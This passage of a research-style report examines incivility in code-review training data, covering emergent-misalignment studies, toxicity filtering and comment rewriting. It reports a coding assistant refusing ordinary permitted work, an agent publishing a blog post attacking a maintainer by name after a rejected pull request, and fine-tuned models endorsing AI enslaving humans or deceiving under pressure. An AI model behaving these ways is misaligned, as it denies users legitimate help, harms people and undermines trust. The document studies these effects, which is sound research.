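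Their study offers weak evidence that the agents are more civil than CodeReviewer's human reviewers. They read 470 discussions in which a developer had replied to an agent's comment without marking it as resolved, and sorted them into ten categories. Developers called suggestions wrong, unnecessary or already dealt with, but none of the categories concerns rudeness by the agent. If 1.23% of the agents' comments were uncivil, a typical set of 470 would contain about six. However, developers may not complain about a bot's rudeness, and six complaints would be too few to stand out.

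The same collection would allow a much better test. If the agents purely imitated CodeReviewer, about 670 of the 54,713 comments would be uncivil. A random sample of 300 would then have only a 2.4% chance of containing none, so finding none would be good evidence that these agents are more civil than their likely training data. Reading 300 comments would take about two and a half hours at the pace of Rahman and colleagues' annotators.

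Other recent studies measure only something similar. In *How AI Coding Agents Communicate*, Watanabe, Tsuchida and colleagues (2026) counted uses of 15 polite phrases, such as "please" and "happy to", in 33,596 pull request descriptions by five agents. Cursor's descriptions scored high for politeness, yet Cursor received the largest share of negative comments from human reviewers. A count of polite phrases also can't detect incivility, because an uncivil comment such as "Could you please run this before wasting our time?" can contain two of them.

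Watanabe and colleagues ran a tone classifier, but only on comments by people. *More Code, Less Reuse* (2026) also leaves out bots' comments, and compares how people react to pull requests by agents and by other people. *A Survey of Code Review Benchmarks and Evaluation Practices* (2026) lists toxicity among the things researchers try to detect in review comments, and treats generating comments as a separate task.

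Sarcastic replies to agents may become training data. StarCoder 2's developers removed comments by bots and kept those by people. The same rule applied to today's pull requests would delete Copilot's suggestion and could keep the reply telling it to go home. The training data would then include the insult without showing that it was aimed at a machine.

### Two incidents

Without measurements, people may point to incidents in which a coding assistant behaved badly. In March 2025, Ars Technica reported on a developer who was using Cursor, an AI code editor, to build a racing game. After about 800 lines of code, the assistant refused to continue. It wrote, "I cannot generate code for you, as that would be completing your work", and advised the developer to work out the logic themselves. The refusal reminded some readers of Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site where experienced programmers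 often tell beginners to do their own work.

The reply was patronising but contained no insult, so many definitions of incivility would not cover it. Its cause is unclear, partly because Cursor offers models from several companies and adds its own instructions to what the user types. The refusal could have come from those instructions, from post-training that discourages doing people's homework, or from imitation of programmers' forums. Even if the model was imitating its training data, review comments are only one possible source. StarCoder 2's training data, for instance, includes 11 million Stack Overflow questions with their answers.

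The other incident, in February 2026, was a real attack on a person. An AI agent calling itself MJ Rathbun submitted a pull request to matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed it because the project had reserved that task for human contributors. The agent then published a blog post in which it accused Shambaugh by name of gatekeeping and speculated about the maintainer's motives.

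The agent ran on OpenClaw, open-source software that lets users describe an agent's personality in a text file. The agent's anonymous operator later released that file, which told the agent to hold strong opinions and not to back down. These instructions and the rejection may be enough to explain the post. The agent could also have drawn on the many angry blog posts people have written after disputes in open-source projects. Rude review comments may have contributed, but nothing in the public record separates their effect from that of the instructions, the rejection and the blog posts. To separate them, someone would have to train the same model without those comments and put it in the same situation, with the same instructions, many times.

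## Can rude training text change more than a model's tone?

Fine-tuning a model on bad text in one narrow area can make it behave badly in unrelated areas, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. If uncivil review comments could cause it, they would do more harm than adding occasional rude remarks to generated reviews. No one appears to have tested this on review comments, but experiments with insecure code, bad advice and swearing suggest that a dataset where only about 1% of comments are uncivil is unlikely to cause it.

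### The insecure-code experiment

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 synthetic coding tasks. In each example, a user asked for help with code, and the response was code with a security hole and no warning or explanation. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new tasks. It also gave misaligned answers to 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code, compared with 0% for the original GPT-4o. It said that AIs should enslave humans, praised Nazi ideology and gave illegal advice.

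In the usual scoring, another language model rates each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment with human values and for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it is coherent but scores below 30 for alignment. The misalignment rate depends heavily on the questions. The 20% comes from eight selected questions, and *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) notes that a wider set of 48 gave 6%.

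Three controls helped narrow down the cause. Fine-tuning on secure code did not produce similar misalignment, and neither did fine-tuning a model to stop refusing harmful requests. Nor did fine-tuning on the same insecure code when the users had asked for it, for example to teach a class. Betley and colleagues therefore suggest that the apparent intent behind the responses matters more than their content, since insecure code looks malicious when slipped to a user but not when the user requested it.

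Later work makes the third control less convincing. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) trained GPT-4.1 on the requested insecure code and then put the test questions in a similar classroom setting, where the model gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time. When Nadaf fine-tuned a smaller model, Qwen2.5-14B, on each kind of insecure code, the requested kind produced at least as much misalignment as the other.

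If intent does matter, a rude but accurate review comment is a poor match for the insecure-code data. A reviewer who writes "Did you even run this?" and then points out the crash is still trying to get working code merged. A polite comment that approves code with a security hole is a closer match, and a toxicity filter would keep it.

### Personas learned in pretraining

The leading explanation is that fine-tuning strengthens a character the model can already imitate. Pretraining text includes many kinds of speaker, and a model learns to continue the text of each. If the fine-tuning data looks like something a malicious speaker would write, making the model more like that speaker lowers the loss, and the model also picks up the speaker's other habits.

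Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI found evidence for this inside GPT-4o in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into features that each tend to respond to a recognisable kind of text. They looked for features that became more active after fine-tuning on bad advice or insecure code, then strengthened or weakened these features directly to see which changed the model's behaviour.

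The most influential feature was a "toxic persona" feature, which responds to quotes from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the fine-tuned models less misaligned. Several of the next most influential features relate to sarcasm, and one responds to scathing reviews of entertainment and other experiences.

These features are the most direct link between emergent misalignment and rude code review, because mocking a pull request may activate some of the same features as mocking a film. But Wang and colleagues trained their models on bad advice and insecure code, not sarcasm, so their results don't show that sarcastic training text would strengthen the toxic persona.

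Nadaf's experiments suggest that character and style are mostly separate, at least in Qwen2.5-14B. Nadaf gave the model identical answers after a system prompt that described the speaker as either reckless or careful, and recorded how the model's internal activity differed. About 82% of this "persona subspace" lay outside a similar subspace for writing style. Blocking the persona subspace during fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0%, but it also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour in the training data. A change of tone alone might therefore affect a model's character only slightly, though contempt for the reader could be closer to character than to style.

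Emergent misalignment can also be easy to reverse. After training on insecure code had made a GPT-4o model misaligned, Wang and colleagues trained it on secure code for 35 steps of four examples each, and its misalignment score fell to 0.1%. Training on correct health advice instead lowered the score to 0.5%. This suggests that ordinary post-training could undo much of the damage from earlier bad data.

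The repair may be incomplete, though. Dubiński and colleagues trained a similar model on 10,000 benign chat examples, and it then appeared aligned on the plain questions. When a system prompt asked for answers formatted as a Python string, 0.41% of them were misaligned, about ten times the rate without that prompt. That rate is still low, but a model that reviews code normally receives prompts full of code.

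### An experiment with swearing

*Profanity causes emergent misalignment, but with qualitatively different results than insecure code* (Hunter, 2025) tested rude language directly. Hunter collected a model's answers to requests for information on random Wikipedia topics, then had another model rewrite them with frequent swearing while keeping the facts. Two models screened the results and rejected any rewrite that was hostile to the reader, added speculation or insulted a group. About 2,000 answers passed both checks.

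Hunter fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model, on these answers and trained a control model on the original, clean ones. Both models then answered the eight questions from the insecure-code experiment.

The automatic judge was biased against swearing. It gave 10 out of 100 to a harmless but profane description of the Svalbard seed vault. Hunter switched to a different judge and added an instruction that profanity was acceptable, which reduced the bias but did not remove it.

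Hunter then read the 75 answers that the judge had rated worst, and considered 10 clearly malicious and another two selfish but not malicious. The control model produced no malicious answers. In one of the 75, the model used a wish to demand the whereabouts of a woman who had left. Many of the others were crude or odd but harmless, such as a wish for an FBI file about the Doors. Hunter concluded that all of them fitted the persona of "someone who swears a lot", which is consistent with OpenAI's explanation.

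The model's overall rate of misalignment was probably much lower than 10 in 75, because the 75 were the worst-rated answers. A judge with the same bias could lead a study of rude text to overstate the danger. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, a benchmark paper from November 2026, warns that results in this field depend on the choice of judge and scoring thresholds, and that misalignment can be hard to tell apart from a loss of ability.

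The experiment has other limits. One person made nearly all the final judgements and could tell from the swearing which model had written an answer. Family members checked ten of the judgements. The model was small, and every training example was profane, whereas only about one comment in 80 in the CodeReviewer dataset is uncivil. The screening also removed hostility towards the reader, which is what makes many review comments uncivil. The training data was closer to "Damn, good catch" than to "Did you even run this?", so the experiment provides little evidence about the effect of contempt.

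In a later draft, *Geometric structure of emergent misalignment*, Hunter compared the internal changes in six misaligned models. The change from training on profanity had little in common with the change from training on bad medical advice, and pointed slightly the opposite way. The profane model was verbally aggressive but mostly still helpful. The comparison included only one profanity model, so some of the difference could be chance.

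Even harmless but odd training text can make a model slightly more likely to give harmful answers. *Will Any Crap Cause Emergent Misalignment?* fine-tuned GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, on 200 correct, toilet-themed answers. The model occasionally gave harmful answers, more often than a control trained on normal answers to the same questions. Owain Evans, one of the researchers behind the insecure-code experiment, commented that fine-tuning on benign data can by itself produce misalignment rates of 1–2%. A study of uncivil comments would therefore need a control model trained on civil ones.

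### Text by people and text by language models

Language models wrote Hunter's profane examples and the harmful examples in most other experiments on emergent misalignment. Human-written text, such as the review comments in CodeReviewer, seems less likely to cause this misalignment.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) make the most direct comparison in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. They first fine-tuned four open models of 7 to 27 billion parameters on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice written by a language model. Between 17% and 35% of the models' answers were then misaligned. Features for sarcasm and manipulation became more active, as in OpenAI's study.

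The researchers then searched a million web documents for those that most strongly activated the features that could cause misalignment. Many were about villains, domination or abuse. The sarcasm features responded to irony, mockery and cynical criticism on many topics. For each of three features, the researchers selected up to 1,000 documents and cleaned up the formatting. A language model wrote a user prompt for each document, and the document served as the answer.

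Training on these human-written documents did not reliably cause misalignment. The rate never exceeded 4.6%, and the model with that rate also gave incoherent answers 32% of the time. The researchers also had a language model write new question-and-answer pairs based on the same documents. These had a clearer effect, as the results for Gemma 3 27B, the largest model, show:

| Training text | Misaligned answers | Incoherent answers |
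|---|---|---|
| Good medical advice by a language model | 0% | 1.3% |
| Harmful medical advice by a language model | 35.0% | 5.4% |
| Human-written web documents | 4.6% | 32.1% |
| New question-and-answer pairs based on those documents | 10.4% | 9.6% |

When the researchers based the new pairs on random documents instead, the misalignment rate was 4.0%, so the content of the selected documents contributed to the 10.4% rate.

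Wang and colleagues had similar results with human-written data. This data made models broadly misaligned only when the fine-tuned model had also become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"* (2025) reports on further pretraining with posts from Twitter/X. Safety got worse both with junk posts and in the control condition without them, and it did not change steadily with the amount of junk.

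These results are reassuring about human-written review comments, but web documents, unlike comment-generation data, are not in a question-and-answer format. Vetter and colleagues could not tell whether their synthetic pairs worked better because of that format or because of how language models phrase things. Human comments should be fairly safe if phrasing is the reason, but they may be less safe than web documents if format is. A blog post is an awkward answer to any prompt, which may also be why training on the documents made the models incoherent.

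But the documents were more extreme than most review comments. If accounts of villains and domination don't reliably cause misalignment, an impatient comment about a missing length check seems even less likely to.

### How large the bad share must be

The amount of bad data needed to cause harm varies widely across experiments that mix good and bad data. Wang and colleagues kept the dataset at 6,000 examples and varied the share of bad ones. Misalignment appeared when 25% of the examples were subtly wrong health advice, but with insecure code it appeared only at 75%. The toxic persona feature was already more active at 5% bad data, when the misalignment score was still zero.

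*How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* (Ouyang, T and Jin, 2025) found even higher thresholds for GPT-4o. Training on wrong answers about finance, health or law noticeably harmed alignment only when more than 75% of the data was wrong. Wrong code had no such effect at any share tested. However, the paper is inconsistent, since its discussion section reports a tenfold rise in dangerous and misaligned outputs when just 10–25% of the data was wrong.

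The study whose share of harmful data was closest to the share of uncivil comments found a much larger effect. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, mixed harmful medical advice into ordinary fine-tuning data and tested whether models would contradict their own beliefs under pressure. With 1% harmful advice, the honesty score fell by 25% in Qwen2.5-7B and by 8% in Llama 3.1 8B, compared with the original models. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) also reports substantial dishonesty from shares of 1–5%.

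Hu and colleagues' second test gave less clear results. Llama's deception rate was 25.7% after training on ordinary data alone, 21.1% when 5% of the data was harmful advice, 30.6% at 30% and 26.7% at 50%. The published rates imply a test of about 180 questions, so each has a standard error of roughly three percentage points, and much of the variation could be noise. Harmful medical advice is also very different from a rude but correct review comment. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) finds that even examples of bad advice differ in how much they contribute to misalignment, so a threshold for one kind of text may not apply to another.

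Small shares of bad data can also have effects that ordinary tests miss. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code mixed with benign chat. Even when 90% of the data was insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of the model's answers to the usual test questions were misaligned. But when a system prompt asked for a Python string, 22.3% were misaligned with just 20% insecure code, and some still were with 5%. Diluting the bad data had mostly confined the misalignment to prompts that resembled that data.

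Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found that diluting unusual training examples with ordinary ones can even strengthen their effect. They trained Qwen3-8B on 600 requests from a user called Michael, each answered with an outdated 19th-century bird name. The model then adopted a 19th-century persona in 8.1% of its answers to Michael. Adding 20,000 similar requests from other users, answered with modern bird names, raised this to 71.9%, although the outdated names made up only 2.9% of the combined data. The contrast apparently taught the model that the name "Michael" was the cue for old-fashioned answers.

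The effect requires a trigger, a recognisable feature that the bad examples have and the clean ones lack. In a related experiment with number sequences, removing the names always eliminated the effect. The effect also requires enough bad examples. In that experiment, about 500 among 100,000 clean ones (0.5%) were enough.

### Applying this to review comments

CodeReviewer may contain enough uncivil comments for such an effect. If 1.23% of the 118,000 training examples for comment generation are uncivil, there are about 1,450. What the dataset lacks is a clear trigger. Careless code or a tense discussion makes incivility more likely, but most comments in those situations are still civil. (Labelling every uncivil comment would create one on purpose.)

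Broad misalignment therefore seems unlikely in a dataset where about 1% of the comments are uncivil and written by humans. Most studies that found strong effects used text written by language models, and the main exceptions to the high thresholds involved dangerous advice or a trigger. Swearing had a fairly mild effect even when every example contained it. Incivility in such a dataset is more of a concern for the tone of generated reviews than for the model's wider behaviour.

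The evidence is weaker for smaller changes confined to code review, such as a model becoming quicker to assume that an author is incompetent. Plain questions about boredom or ruling the world would probably not reveal such a change. The experiments also mostly trained models to write the bad text, so they provide little evidence about code refinement, where the uncivil comment is only part of the input.

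A direct test would be feasible, since Ben Sghaier and colleagues' model marked 2,172 CodeReviewer comments as uncivil, about as many examples as Hunter used. Researchers could fine-tune one model on these comments and their code changes, and another on the same number of civil comments from the same projects. They could ask both models the usual eight questions, once plainly and once in the format of a code review. Because dilution can strengthen an effect, they would also need to compare models trained on the full dataset with and without its uncivil comments.

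## What happens when toxic text is filtered out?

Removing toxic text from pretraining data makes a base model write less toxic text. It also makes the model worse at recognising toxicity and, if the filter removes a lot, worse at unrelated tasks. The evidence comes mostly from experiments on web pages between 2020 and 2023, whose filters removed 2% to 78% of the data. Uncivil comments make up only about 1% of review data, so filtering them should harm the model much less.

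### Experiments on web text

Gehman and colleagues ran an early version of the experiment in 2020. They trained GPT-2 further on roughly 150,000 non-toxic web documents, without changing its original training data. On non-toxic prompts, the model's toxicity probability (the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation in 25) fell from 0.48 to 0.23. Further training on toxic documents instead raised it to 0.77.

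Some toxicity remained after the extra training. For 327 prompts, every model tested, including those modified to be less toxic, wrote at least one continuation that Perspective scored above 0.9. Many of these prompts were toxic themselves. The harmless ones tended to contain an opening quotation mark or the start of a stock phrase, such as "full of".

Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, filtered the data before pretraining. They trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on C4, a large collection of web pages, and three more on versions of C4 without the documents that Perspective scored above 0.2, 0.1 or 0.05.

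| Share of C4 kept | Toxicity probability on non-toxic prompts | Loss on the least toxic text | Loss on the most toxic text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.44 | 2.30 | 2.62 |
| 85% | 0.28 | 2.33 | 3.16 |
| 57% | 0.20 | 2.32 | 3.28 |
| 22% | 0.17 | 2.47 | 3.52 |

The mildest filter achieved more than half of the total reduction and barely affected the model's predictions of non-toxic text. With the strictest filter, the model's overall loss was about the same as that of a model a third the size trained on unfiltered text, and its accuracy at predicting the last word of a passage fell from 50.1% to 34.9%. Its loss on the most toxic text rose by 0.9, meaning it gave each token about 2.5 times less probability on average.

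Even the mildest filter removed mostly harmless text. It removed 15% of C4 documents, although only 0.6% score 0.5 or higher on Perspective. At least 96% of the removed documents therefore scored below 0.5, which means they were more likely harmless than toxic by Perspective's estimate.

Human raters agreed that the filtered models were less toxic, but judged against their ratings, Perspective became less reliable as the filtering got stricter. After strong filtering, the raters judged most outputs that Perspective still scored above 0.75 to be harmless. Of the most strictly filtered model's outputs that scored above 0.5, 30.2% contained the word "gay".

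Welbl and colleagues also tried checking the model's output instead of filtering its training data. The unfiltered model generated up to four continuations, and a separate classifier picked an acceptable one. This reduced the toxicity probability to 0.05, well below what the strictest training filter achieved. A team that only wants civil comments from a review model could do the same, but it would need a detector that works on developers' language.

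In *Mitigating harm in language models with conditional-likelihood filtration*, Ngo, Raterink and colleagues (2021) used a language model as the filter. They wrote hateful statements as trigger phrases, appended each one to the opening of a document, and had a model with 1.5 billion parameters calculate how likely the phrase was to follow. They removed documents for which a phrase was a likely continuation, because those documents probably expressed similar views. This filter and a list of banned words together removed 3.7% of the dataset. Models with 355 million parameters trained on the remaining data had lower maximum toxicity than models trained on unfiltered data or on data filtered only with the word list.

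Most of what this filter flagged was harmless too. Human evaluators judged 83% of the flagged documents non-harmful and 9% harmful. Another 6% either argued against hateful views or discussed them without endorsing them. In a separate test with smaller models, filtering with the word list alone lowered accuracy at predicting the last word of a passage from 49.0% to 46.2%.

The same method could in principle find contemptuous review comments that contain no swear words. A trigger such as "You shouldn't be writing code" might be likely to follow "Did you even run this?" but not "This crashes on an empty list." Ngo and colleagues could not get reliable results using smaller models as the filter, though, and nobody seems to have tried triggers on review comments.

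The largest of these studies is by Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*. They trained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters each, some of them on versions of C4 filtered with Perspective. Stricter filtering reduced toxic output but also made the models worse at identifying toxic text after fine-tuning for that task. It lowered scores on most kinds of question answering as well:

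| What the filter removed | Share of C4 kept | Average change in question-answering score |
|---|---|---|
| Documents scoring above 0.95 | 98% | +0.2 |
| Above 0.9 | 95% | −0.7 |
| Above 0.7 | 86% | −1.2 |
| Above 0.5 | 76% | −2.0 |
| Above 0.3 | 61% | −2.7 |
| The least toxic documents | 92% | +1.7 |

Longpre and colleagues suggest that the lower scores may simply reflect the smaller amount of training data. That is probably not the whole explanation, because the average score rose by 1.2 when they instead removed the 27% of C4 that a classifier rated lowest for quality. Toxic documents in C4 were 2.5 times as long as the average document and rated higher for quality than non-toxic ones, so they may have contained more worth learning. A proper test would compare the toxicity filter with random removal of the same amount of text.

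The two C4 studies also show that a cut-off score alone is a poor guide to how much text a filter will remove. Longpre and colleagues removed 39% of their data at a cut-off of 0.3, while Welbl and colleagues removed only 15% at the stricter cut-off of 0.2. One likely reason is that Longpre and colleagues used a version of C4 without its usual word-list filter. Perspective also changed over time.

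The first row of the table is the most relevant to review data. Removing 2% of the documents there did no measurable harm to question answering, so removing about 1% of review comments shouldn't do much harm either. The benefit depends on how many uncivil comments the detector finds. If Ben Sghaier and colleagues' labelling model found only half of the uncivil comments in CodeReviewer, deleting the comments it marked would roughly halve how often a model that simply imitated the data was uncivil.

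### Does the effect survive post-training?

These studies measured toxic output in base models, but most people use models that have had post-training. If post-training makes a model polite regardless of its pretraining data, filtering that data may make little difference to the finished model.

The most informative experiment on this question filtered out text about AI rather than toxic text. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether training on text about misbehaving AI makes a model misbehave. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters, and for one of them used a word list to remove most discussion of AI, about 9% of the pretraining data. They replaced the removed text by repeating other documents, so a smaller dataset can't explain the result. The models answered questions that each offered an aligned and a misaligned action. On the main set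 of questions, the unfiltered base model chose the misaligned action 45% of the time and the filtered one 31%.

All the models then went through the same post-training. With a system prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the unfiltered model's rate fell to 34%. Post-training and the prompt together lowered the rate nearly as much as filtering alone had. Tice and colleagues report that differences between the models persisted, but their ranking changed. Adding stories about misaligned AI had raised the base model's rate from 45% to 51%, yet after post-training that model did better than the unfiltered one. A base model's behaviour is therefore an unreliable guide to how the finished assistant will behave.

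Post-training may have a stronger effect on rudeness than on the behaviour Tice and colleagues tested. They point out that their post-training safety data dealt largely with toxicity and misuse, while their questions were about deception, seeking power and similar behaviour. Filtering out toxic text earlier in training is less necessary if the model is later trained explicitly not to write it.

Filtering can also have unwanted effects on safety. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 1.7 billion parameters, one of them only on text rated safe. The others were also trained, starting at different points, on examples of refusals and on harmful text that a language model had rewritten to explain the danger. Under ordinary sampling, the base model trained only on safe text was the most likely to comply with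 harmful requests. None of the four training schedules included the original harmful text, so this result doesn't show that filtering is worse than leaving such text in unchanged. It also concerns compliance with harmful requests, which is quite different from rudeness in code review.

The stage of training at which a model sees the comments also matters. Tice and colleagues' synthetic documents had a larger effect on the base model when they were added only near the end of its training than when they were spread throughout. Gehman and colleagues changed GPT-2's behaviour considerably with a short period of extra training. For comment-generation models that finish their training on review comments, filtering the fine-tuning data is therefore likely to matter more than filtering the pretraining data.

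### Filtering words instead of whole comments

A filter can remove a rude phrase and keep the rest of the comment. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens to try to keep a model ignorant of medicine without harming its knowledge of biology. A small classifier marked each token in the training data as medical or not. In one version, they set the loss mask to 0 for medical tokens, so the model read them but never learned to predict them. In the other, they also replaced the tokens with a placeholder.

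For the same reduction in medical ability, filtering tokens harmed the models' ability in biology less than filtering documents did. In the largest models, which had 1.8 billion parameters, document filtering made a model as bad at predicting medical text as an unfiltered model trained with about a thirtieth of the computing power. When the medical tokens were replaced instead, the model was as bad as one trained with a seven-thousandth.

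A token filter could mask "Did you even run this? Anyone with a week of Python knows" in the invented comment about the `average` function and keep "it crashes on an empty list. Check the length before dividing." The model would still learn the diagnosis and the fix. Training such a filter requires labels for individual words, which *ToxiSpanSE* has already collected for toxic review comments.

Sarcasm is harder to remove by masking rude phrases. The comment "Nice, an average that works until somebody uses it" contains none, and its criticism can't be separated from its mockery.

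Rathi and Radford themselves discuss another way that toxicity differs from medical knowledge. A model that has never learned to predict medical terms can easily tell them apart from familiar words. Rathi and Radford found that models trained with the placeholder learned to refuse medical questions at about twice the rate of an unfiltered model. But toxic text mostly consists of ordinary words that the model has learned elsewhere, so this contrast isn't available. For example, "anyone", "week" and "Python" would remain in the training data after the filter had masked the insult.

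More encouragingly for review data, they also found that even a weak classifier could work well as a filter, given enough pretraining compute, if they lowered its threshold so that it caught more of the target text but also raised more false alarms. Review datasets can lose a few civil comments without much harm, so someone using a toxicity detector to delete comments should set the threshold lower than someone using it to label them.

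### Whose text gets removed

Toxicity classifiers tend to give higher scores to text in African-American English and to text that mentions minority groups. A filter built on one removes more of that text, and the resulting model is worse at predicting it. Welbl and colleagues measured this by comparing the loss of models trained on filtered and unfiltered text on the same passages. Without filtering, the loss was already higher on tweets in African-American English (5.53) than on tweets in White-aligned English (4.77), and filtering increased it more for the tweets in African-American English.

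Filtering also made the models worse at predicting text about particular groups. The unfiltered model predicted Wikipedia sentences about male and female actors equally well, but the filtered models were worse at the sentences about women. Sentences about Hispanic Americans had the lowest loss of any ethnic group before filtering and the largest increase after it.

Two other studies from 2021 found similar problems. Xu and colleagues found that reducing toxicity can amplify social biases, which Welbl and colleagues say is consistent with their own results. Dodge and colleagues found that C4's word-list filter disproportionately removed text associated with minority identities, and that African-American English made up only 0.07% of the documents in C4. With so little of the dialect in the data, a biased filter can easily remove much of the text a model would have learned it from.

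Automatic scores can also misrepresent the result. Perspective still gave higher toxicity scores to Welbl and colleagues' strictest model when the prompts were in African-American English, with a toxicity probability of 0.22 compared with 0.14 for the other dialect, but human raters found similar levels of toxicity for both.

These results come from tweets and web pages, and a filter on code review may affect different people. Sarker and colleagues' survey of GitHub suggests that a filter would remove some developers' jokes about their own mistakes and would remove more from gaming projects than from others. Developers who write bluntly in a second language, like the sender of the disputed Linux email, could also lose more comments. Since only about 1% of comments could be removed, the dataset's overall make-up would not change much, but the losses could matter for a model meant to serve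 one of those communities.

### What developers of code models filter

Developers of code models have generally paid more attention to quality than to tone. Longpre and colleagues list 17 well-known language models released up to early 2023, and only four used a toxicity filter. The two code models on the list, AlphaCode and CodeGen, used only quality rules. StarCoder 2's developers didn't select pull requests by tone either.

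When IBM built its Granite Code models in 2024, it counted words from a list of hateful, abusive and profane terms in each code file, including the programmers' comments, and removed files whose count exceeded a threshold.

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an open-weight model built largely for coding. The company removed sexual and other "not safe for work" content and sensitive personal data from its pretraining corpus. For the next stage, it chose GitHub issues, commits and pull requests by their quality, completeness, complexity and the skills they cover. Tone is not among these criteria. It also excluded projects with few stars, which may slightly increase the share of rude comments, since Sarker and colleagues found more toxicity in popular projects.

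Filtering data for quality doesn't reliably remove toxicity. In Longpre and colleagues' experiments, models trained on data filtered for quality wrote more toxic text than the unfiltered model, even though they did better on most tasks. Those filters scored how closely a web page resembled sources such as Wikipedia and books, so a filter designed for pull requests might behave differently.

Developers also have reason to be careful with filters designed for general web text. Reflection AI calculated that a standard set of web filters would have removed 80–88% of the tokens in its final web datasets for code, mathematics and science. Those filters check features such as document length rather than tone, but toxicity detectors can also misjudge technical text, for example by flagging a sentence about killing a process.

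### Filters made for review comments

The best-tested filters for review comments target comments that are useless as training examples, whatever their tone. In *Too Noisy To Learn*, Liu, Lin and Thongtanunam (2025) call a comment valid if it clearly asks for an improvement to the code and noisy if it doesn't. They classified 270 random comments from CodeReviewer's training set by hand and found 172 valid (64%). They then had language models classify comments, and 66% to 85% of the comments the models accepted were valid, depending on the model and prompt.

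Keeping only the accepted comments made the training set 25–66% smaller, leaving about 39,000 of 117,000 examples at the strictest setting. Models trained on the smaller sets still did better than a model trained on everything. Their comments were 12.4–13.0% closer to valid human comments, as measured by BLEU. Liu and colleagues also rated the comments as up to 24% more informative and up to 11% more relevant.

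This is a much better result than any toxicity filter achieved on general tasks, and it shows that a comment generator can lose a large part of its training data without getting worse. Removing another 1% for tone would hardly be noticeable. However, the improvement is little evidence about the effect of incivility, because the filter was not designed to detect it. One of Liu and colleagues' examples of a noisy comment is the polite "Why do we have this flag?" By their definition, the rude comment about the empty list is valid, because the reviewer points out a bug and asks for a specific fix.

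Centellas-Claros, Pakarati-Cofre and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training Data for Generating Code Review Comments*, found an even larger share of unsuitable examples. Two reviewers read 383 random pairs of code changes and comments from CodeReviewer's training set. They asked whether each comment was useful feedback that a model could be expected to write after seeing only the change. They judged 184 pairs (48%) unsuitable, for these reasons:

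| Reason | Pairs | Example of the problem |
|---|---|---|
| No action requested | 98 | The reviewer asks for an explanation |
| Depends on missing context | 61 | The comment concerns code outside the displayed change |
| Unclear meaning | 25 | The reviewer isn't sure there is a problem |

None of the categories concerns tone, which isn't surprising because a sample of 383 comments would contain only about five uncivil ones if 1.23% were uncivil. In this dataset, a comment is about 39 times as likely to be unsuitable for one of these reasons as to be marked uncivil. A developer with a limited budget for cleaning the data would improve the model's comments more by starting with the unsuitable ones.

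Automatically telling suitable comments from unsuitable ones is still difficult. Centellas-Claros and colleagues tested two older OpenAI models, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o-mini, in twelve combinations of model, prompt and input. On their own sample, the best F1 score for suitable comments was 0.65, compared with 0.55 for random guessing. Describing the categories in the prompt made little difference. Current models may do better, but some of the difficulty comes from the task itself, because a comment that depends on missing context can look sensible on its own.

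### How much technical content is lost

Filtering out uncivil comments also removes whatever a model could learn from them about code. Ben Sghaier and colleagues used their labelling model to score the relevance of every comment in the dataset. Uncivil comments averaged 5.60 out of 10, compared with 8.26 for civil ones, so they are worse training examples on average but still have considerable value.

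Deleting uncivil comments would remove little technical content. They make up 1.23% of the comments and, if relevance scores are a fair measure of technical content, about 0.8% of that content. Deleting them would raise the dataset's average relevance from 8.23 to 8.26. Neither the loss nor the improvement is likely to be detectable in a comparison of trained models.

The gap between 5.60 and 8.26 may also be exaggerated. The same language model rated both tone and relevance, and it could have given a comment a lower relevance score for being rude. Human raters could check this by scoring the comments with the insults hidden. If the gap is real, a filter like Liu and colleagues' already removes many uncivil comments, because they tend to contain less about the code.

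Comments that average 5.60 can also be very different from one another. Some uncivil comments only vent, such as "What a mess", and removing them does a model no harm. Others identify a serious bug. Reviewers may well be rudest about the most careless mistakes. If so, deleting their comments would remove an unusually large share of the examples of such mistakes. A filter that checked both tone and content could delete the venting and leave the bug reports to be handled differently.

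## Do models trained on rewritten comments perform better?

Models trained on rewritten review comments score higher on the usual metric than models trained on the originals. But part of the gain comes from how that metric works, and very little of it can come from the comments being more civil. The evidence comes mainly from CuREV and CuREV+, two versions of the CodeReviewer dataset in which Ben Sghaier and colleagues had a language model reword the comments.

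### How the rewriting works

CuREV starts from the same grading that produced the 1.23% figure for uncivil comments. Llama-3.1-70B labelled each of the 176,613 comments as civil or uncivil and scored its relevance, clarity and conciseness from 1 to 10. Ben Sghaier and colleagues then dropped 5,895 comments with a relevance score below 4, because better wording can't make an irrelevant comment relevant. Two of their examples are "Same here etc :)" and "This is gross". The second is arguably uncivil too, so this step probably removed some uncivil comments before the rewriting.

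Llama rewrote the remaining 170,718 comments. Each prompt included the comment and the code change, with instructions to make the comment civil, clear and concise without changing its core message or intent. Llama then graded the rewrites and labelled them all civil. This is weak evidence that they are civil, because a model that fails to detect some kinds of rudeness in people's comments may also fail to detect them in its own.

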